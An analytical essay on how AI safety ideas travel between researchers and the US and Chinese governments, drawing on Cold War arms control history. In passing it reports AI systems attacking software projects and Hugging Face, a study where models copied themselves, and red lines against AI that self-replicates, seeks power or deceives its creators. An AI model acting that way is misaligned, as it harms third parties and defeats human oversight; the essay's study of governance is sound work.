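MAIM was an attempt to appeal to both hawks and doves. "Superintelligence Strategy" combined it with measures to make the United States more competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and gave people who fear superintelligence a reason to expect governments to stop it. But people who share much of that fear, including researchers at MIRI, have criticized it. MAIM identifies a danger that rivals share, but it doesn't set a limit on how capable an AI may be, and its threats may make a crisis worse.

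Red lines set clearer limits, but they appeal most to people who already want to stop building more capable systems. A company that thinks it can build them safely has little reason to accept an outright ban.

The idea with the widest support seems to be that AI should not become more capable faster than people learn to monitor and control it. Pachocki and Kaplan, whose companies compete, both accept this, as do many of the researchers who would rather limit computing power. Someone who wants a pause could see it as a first step, while a company can see it as a way to keep building. The same ambiguity let both gradualists and sceptics support arms control. But Davidmanheim wants all training to stop until there are agreed rules, and Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to him, doubts that anyone will soon be able to show that it is safe to resume. There is also little sign yet that people who prioritise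 a national lead would accept a common ceiling, since it would stop the leader first and let rivals catch up.

The idea also doesn't fully explain why one government should want its rival to succeed. Schelling could tell Americans to be glad that Soviet submarines were hard to find, because a rival with a secure force had less reason to shoot first. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a reliable way of monitoring models. Each government should want the other to have one, since an AI system that escaped control in one country could harm both. But better control would also make it easier for a rival to use a superintelligence for its own purposes, the other outcome Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to fear.

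## How AI safety ideas reach governments and cross between the United States and China

An agreement to monitor AI would need experts whom officials in both Washington and Beijing will listen to. Arms control experts got officials on both sides of the Cold War to listen through a fairly small number of well-placed people and many meetings. AI safety researchers have more routes into their own governments than the arms controllers had in 1960. The American and Chinese governments were already talking about AI by late 2026, but it is less clear that the researchers had much to do with those talks.

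### Institutes, hearings and company teams

Britain opened the AI Safety Institute, a government body, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests companies' advanced AI models, sometimes before release, and hires many of its staff from the same companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The United States set up its own institute inside the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the American institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, to run its safety work. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before release.

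Eisenhower's and Kennedy's science advisers mostly reviewed weapons that the armed services and their contractors had designed and tested. The AI institutes also run their own experiments. When the British institute replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software project, it gave ministers both an opinion and a result that other researchers could examine.

Researchers also give evidence in public. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside the academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist, had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Russell had co-written a standard textbook on AI. On September 23, 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules for it, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly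 talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The contractors for Safeguard are unlikely to have asked the Senate to restrict missile defence in 1969.

Company safety teams have the shortest route, because they can argue for delaying a model before any official has heard of it. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. But a company can also overrule or close these teams. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had left.

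### Secrets, salaries and somewhere to go

In the Cold War the government held the secrets. A physicist who wanted to know how well an interceptor worked needed a security clearance, which the government could revoke, as it did in 1954 with Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Companies hold most of the secrets about AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the most important capabilities are emerging from AI companies and startups, often before regulators understand the problems they pose. The British institute could run Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards only because Anthropic let it. Unlike Kennedy's advisers with American missiles, a government adviser in 2026 may therefore know less about the strongest models than a junior employee of the company that built them.

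Hearings also suffer from a shortage of experts. In 1969 senators could find former Pentagon officials who had seen the classified studies. Senators today need former employees of AI companies, but Shaw and colleagues say that few people understand both AI and security, and that competition to hire them is strong.

Most members of the President's Science Advisory Committee lived on university salaries, though many also advised weapons contractors. Safety researchers at AI companies get a salary, and usually shares, from the firms whose products they judge. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a warning that frightened investors could cost its safety staff a lot of money. Researchers outside the companies can also have indirect financial ties to them. Much of the money for non-profit safety research has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main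 donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Government institutes seem to have the fewest such ties, but staff who come from a company may expect to go back to one.

When Nixon abolished the science advisory committee in 1973, its members still had their university jobs and had already learned to take their case to Congress. The American AI institute has fared better. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the institute kept testing models. Trump has remained publicly hostile to new rules. On the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice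 Department.

Researchers who lose an argument with the White House can still work at universities, non-profits or the British institute. In 1973, no friendly foreign government would pay scientists to test the weapon they were worried about. Researchers who work for a company are fairly safe from the president but still vulnerable to their employer.

### Company ties

Nathan Matias, who leads a Cornell University research group on the social effects of technology, read Benjamin Wilson's history of the arms controllers in the summer of 2026 and thought much of it could describe AI. In an essay that August, he listed resemblances including technologists who argue that only more research on dangerous systems can protect society, scientists who advise governments while working privately for industry, and whistleblowers who keep profiting from a business they mildly criticise. He suspects that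 AI companies may use "safety" and "alignment" as weapons scientists used "stability", to mean whatever they need at the time. He also wonders whether well-funded people who warn of an apocalypse want to recreate something like the military-industrial complex and its job security.

Matias repeats a story from Wilson's book that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin originally sent *Scientific American* a draft supporting the missile defence system, and that the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it in the published article. If that is right, the two insiders became critics more because of independent editors than because of their own consciences.

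Matias acknowledges that he and other researchers outside the industry have interests too, since they are asking for money for people like themselves when they call for independent tests of AI. He thinks governments, universities, non-profits and auditing firms should offer stable jobs to people who test AI, as they do to people who test medicines and cars.

Financial interest doesn't explain alarm about AI very well. The staff of MIRI are among the most alarmed people in the field, and they want to stop the project that makes AI companies valuable. Company ties probably have more effect on which remedies people recommend. Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for a system of testing, verification and coordinated progress, and Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could meet its requirements most easily. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which distributes open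 models, told the same meeting that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. His company's experience that summer supported his view. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using those models for defence, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

Both remedies could be right, but they also suit the business interests of the people who proposed them. Officials should probably be most careful with advice that would bring the expert's employer more customers.

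The usual reply is that governments need insiders, but few insiders are disinterested. Gardels argues in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the standing to resist the companies and security officials driving it forward. Yet one of the scientists he names, Ya-Qin Zhang, is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, and most people who know the strongest models well work for the companies that make them.

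Still, the access matters. Outsiders know how often Mythos 5 affected real people because Anthropic published the figure. The three reviews of that incident, only one of them by the company, are the best answer to Matias so far. A Cold War equivalent would have been the Pentagon giving Rathjens and Wohlstetter the same file on the SS-9 and letting them both publish. But Anthropic chose to cooperate, and a company with more to hide might not.

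### Meetings between rivals

The closest AI equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by a non-profit called the Safe AI Forum. Its participants include Bengio, Russell and Zhang, as well as the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

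In Beijing they agreed on red lines. Nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice, they proposed ways to enforce this, which Gardels reprints in full:

- Governments would create an international body through which their AI safety authorities could agree on minimum measures, such as registering models and setting "tripwires".
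- Developers would have to show their own governments that a system wouldn't cross a red line. Limited testing would be enough for weaker models. Developers of stronger ones would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the chance of harm is low.
- Independent funds would pay for research on safety and on ways for countries to check one another's claims. Their eventual target would be a third of what goes into AI research and development.

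The last item shows how far the scientists were from having to negotiate, since no finance ministry took part. The proposals for safety cases and early-warning levels are much more practical, partly because some companies already had similar voluntary policies.

Pugwash mattered in the missile defence case because some Soviet delegates initially thought the Americans were wrong. Mikhail Millionshchikov called their argument crazy, so his later retraction was evidence that he had been persuaded. The AI dialogues have produced no comparable change of mind. The participants issued a joint statement after their first meeting, so they seem to have been worried already. Their statements are good evidence that eminent Chinese and Western scientists agree, but not that either group persuaded the other.

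The Chinese participants' access to their own government matters more, and some of them have it. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in June 2024. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor who has taken part, has chaired an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. Their position is roughly similar to Millionshchikov's in the Academy of Sciences, in that they are close enough to officials to pass an idea on as their own professional judgement.

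Researchers from both countries also took part in the April 2025 conference that led to the Singapore Consensus. Research priorities were easier to discuss than red lines because agreeing on them doesn't oblige anyone to stop doing anything. Companies and governments that won't discuss limits may still compare ways of testing models.

The United Nations has a more official body, a 40-member scientific panel on AI that includes Chinese experts and that Bengio co-chaired. Its job is to assess evidence for all governments, somewhat as the ozone assessments did. But the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections, and two days before his summit with Xi, Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A finding may carry less weight in Washington because it comes from the UN.

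The Asilomar process began on April 8 and 9, 2026, when the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people to Pacific Grove, California. Biologists had met at the same place in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Shaw and colleagues, who helped organise the new meeting, wanted to bridge the gap between people who fear human extinction and people who ask only whether a terrorist could use AI to build a bomb. They think most of the practical nuclear and biological risks lie in between. For example, AI might help an already competent state get past a bottleneck in a weapons programme, or persuade leaders that they had a temporary advantage and should use it.

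The organisers later released seven principles. One is to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, and another is to use AI governance to strengthen "strategic stability". Several leading AI companies and several governments have endorsed the process, giving it more official support than Pugwash had in its first year. The organisers say Pugwash inspired them, but they describe a meeting of universities, think tanks, governments, American national laboratories and AI companies, and mention no Chinese participants. They accept that a process led mainly by powerful Western countries and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. A second conference is due in April 2027, with the UN's disarmament research institute as a partner. Until a substantial number of Chinese experts attend, the process is closer to the American summer study of 1960 than to Pugwash.

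### Whether China borrowed the idea

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It listed the risk that AI might someday acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people.

The committee's list came six months after the Beijing red lines, and both include self-copying and power-seeking. Some of the scientists who had agreed to the red lines also advised the Chinese government. This is roughly what we would expect if the committee had borrowed from the red lines. But the committee also listed self-awareness, which the red lines don't mention and Western safety researchers rarely treat as the main danger, so it must have drawn on other sources too.

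The broader idea that people must stay in control of AI appeared in Chinese policy before the international dialogues first met in October 2023. The government's 2017 plan for AI called for the technology to be safe, reliable and controllable. In September 2021 the expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms under which people could halt an AI system at any time, so that AI would always stay under human control. Xi's government used similar wording in its Global AI Governance Initiative, also in October 2023.

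When Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that countries should make sure AI "is always under human control", he was using a phrase that had been in Chinese documents for five years. But Roytburg thought the remark echoed almost word for word what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, including Bengio, who wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

Chinese officials also use "controllable" more broadly than Western researchers usually do. They may mean that the state can control what a technology tells people, or that a foreign supplier can't cut it off. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published that September. Chen worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" would damage social stability, and then about cyberattacks and the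 theft of personal information. He didn't mention human extinction. At about the same time, the Chinese government dismissed warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering".

One reason may be that Chinese companies have had less to fear. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. If Xu is right, Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models catch up, even without another dialogue. By December, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Thorbecke thought the Chinese industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary issue. That fits Xu's explanation, but the spread of ideas from America could also explain it, since the American incidents of that summer were widely reported.

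It helps that Chinese scientists can test the ideas themselves, whereas Lev Artsimovich could only study Donald Brennan's sketch and think about it. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told each to make a working copy of itself. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. "Surpassed" is too strong, because copying files on a machine that already holds them falls far short of escaping onto the internet. But the researchers had taken a danger from an international list and tested a Chinese model for it.

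China probably came up with the general demand for human control itself, but it borrowed at least part of the specific list of dangerous behaviours. Chinese leaders had to work out how to promote a technology that might weaken the state's control, and warnings about AI escaping control fit that problem quite well. Talk of slowing down does not fit, because many in China see it as a way to keep their country behind.

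### What the two governments wrote down

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, but their governments described the agreement differently. The White House wrote specifically about the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written statement.

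The Trump administration restarted talks with China on AI in 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI, but the American government at first did not, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Chinese commerce ministry called their discussion the first dialogue on AI, though it was the first only under Trump.

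The September summit in Washington produced two texts, one Chinese and one American. AI is seventh of the eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The American text is nearly identical except for the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

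The first item on the Chinese list was a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both sides had also promoted in May. Schelling's term "strategic stability" now describes the entire relationship, including trade, so it no longer helps anyone decide which weapons to limit.

In a New York speech before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks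 mentioned this agreement.

| Summit in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No statement about an AI dialogue at first | Written: a dialogue on AI, with no date |
| Washington, September | Written: a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | Written: an "AI" dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Spoken: human involvement in military decisions (Bessent); "joint guardrails" (Trump) | AI should stay "always under human control" |

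An unwritten agreement can be useful, as the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 was, but in that case the United States and the Soviet Union both knew what a test was and could detect each other's larger explosions. Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in three different ways in one interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might require only that a general approve the start of a war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

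The incident channel is in writing but isn't much clearer. Berkowitz found no indication of which incidents would count. As late as November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The channel also has a difficulty that the 1963 hotline did not. Kennedy and Khrushchev used their messages mostly to explain what they themselves intended. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, the company will probably be the first to know, and the president may be the last. The American government can't use the channel to warn China until the company reports the incident, and both the company and the government may prefer to keep quiet if the hospital hasn't noticed.

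### Looking for the experts' fingerprints

Historians can trace the hotline to particular people, including Schelling, who had proposed it before the Cuban missile crisis. So far, the incident channel cannot be traced to anyone in particular, although several people had suggested something similar.

On September 23, Amodei asked the Security Council for a global alert system, and Roytburg noticed how much it resembled Bessent's proposal. But according to Berkowitz, Bessent had already concentrated on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the previous weekend, so Amodei's speech can't have been the source, though he or someone else at Anthropic could have raised the idea privately. Amodei also wanted more than Bessent did. The two governments began with the alerts, while Amodei proposed to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make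 biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and only then create the alert system.

The scientists in Venice had recommended incident reporting two years earlier, and other experts had pressed for talks during 2026. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on the eve of the Beijing summit, argued for talks on the grounds that Chinese models would soon be as good at finding security flaws as the best American ones, so both countries would face the same risks. In July some former American officials made the more hard-headed argument that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (reported in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may persuade American hawks, but Chinese officials can also read it and may become warier of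 talks.

Bessent might not have needed any of this. He had already warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. A Treasury secretary with that worry would want early warning, and the hotline was a famous model for getting it. The experts seem less necessary here than they were for the ABM Treaty, whose central idea struck most people as absurd at first.

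Experts have a longer history of discussing human control over military AI, but their influence on governments is hard to trace. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. One of its leaders was Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The dialogue might well have contributed to the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima. But the Pentagon had already adopted a similar rule for its own nuclear weapons in 2022, so American officials did not need to learn it from the dialogue. The Asilomar principle on nuclear decisions came after the Lima agreement and repeats something both governments had already accepted.

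The influence of AI safety research is clearest in the subject Bessent mentioned before Shenzhen, the testing of advanced models before release. Safety researchers and government institutes did much to develop that practice, and the Venice statement asked governments to require it. Chinese and American specialists could also exchange testing methods without agreeing about the risk of extinction. But in his interview after the summit, Bessent talked about military decisions, chips and trade, and did not say whether the exchange had taken place.
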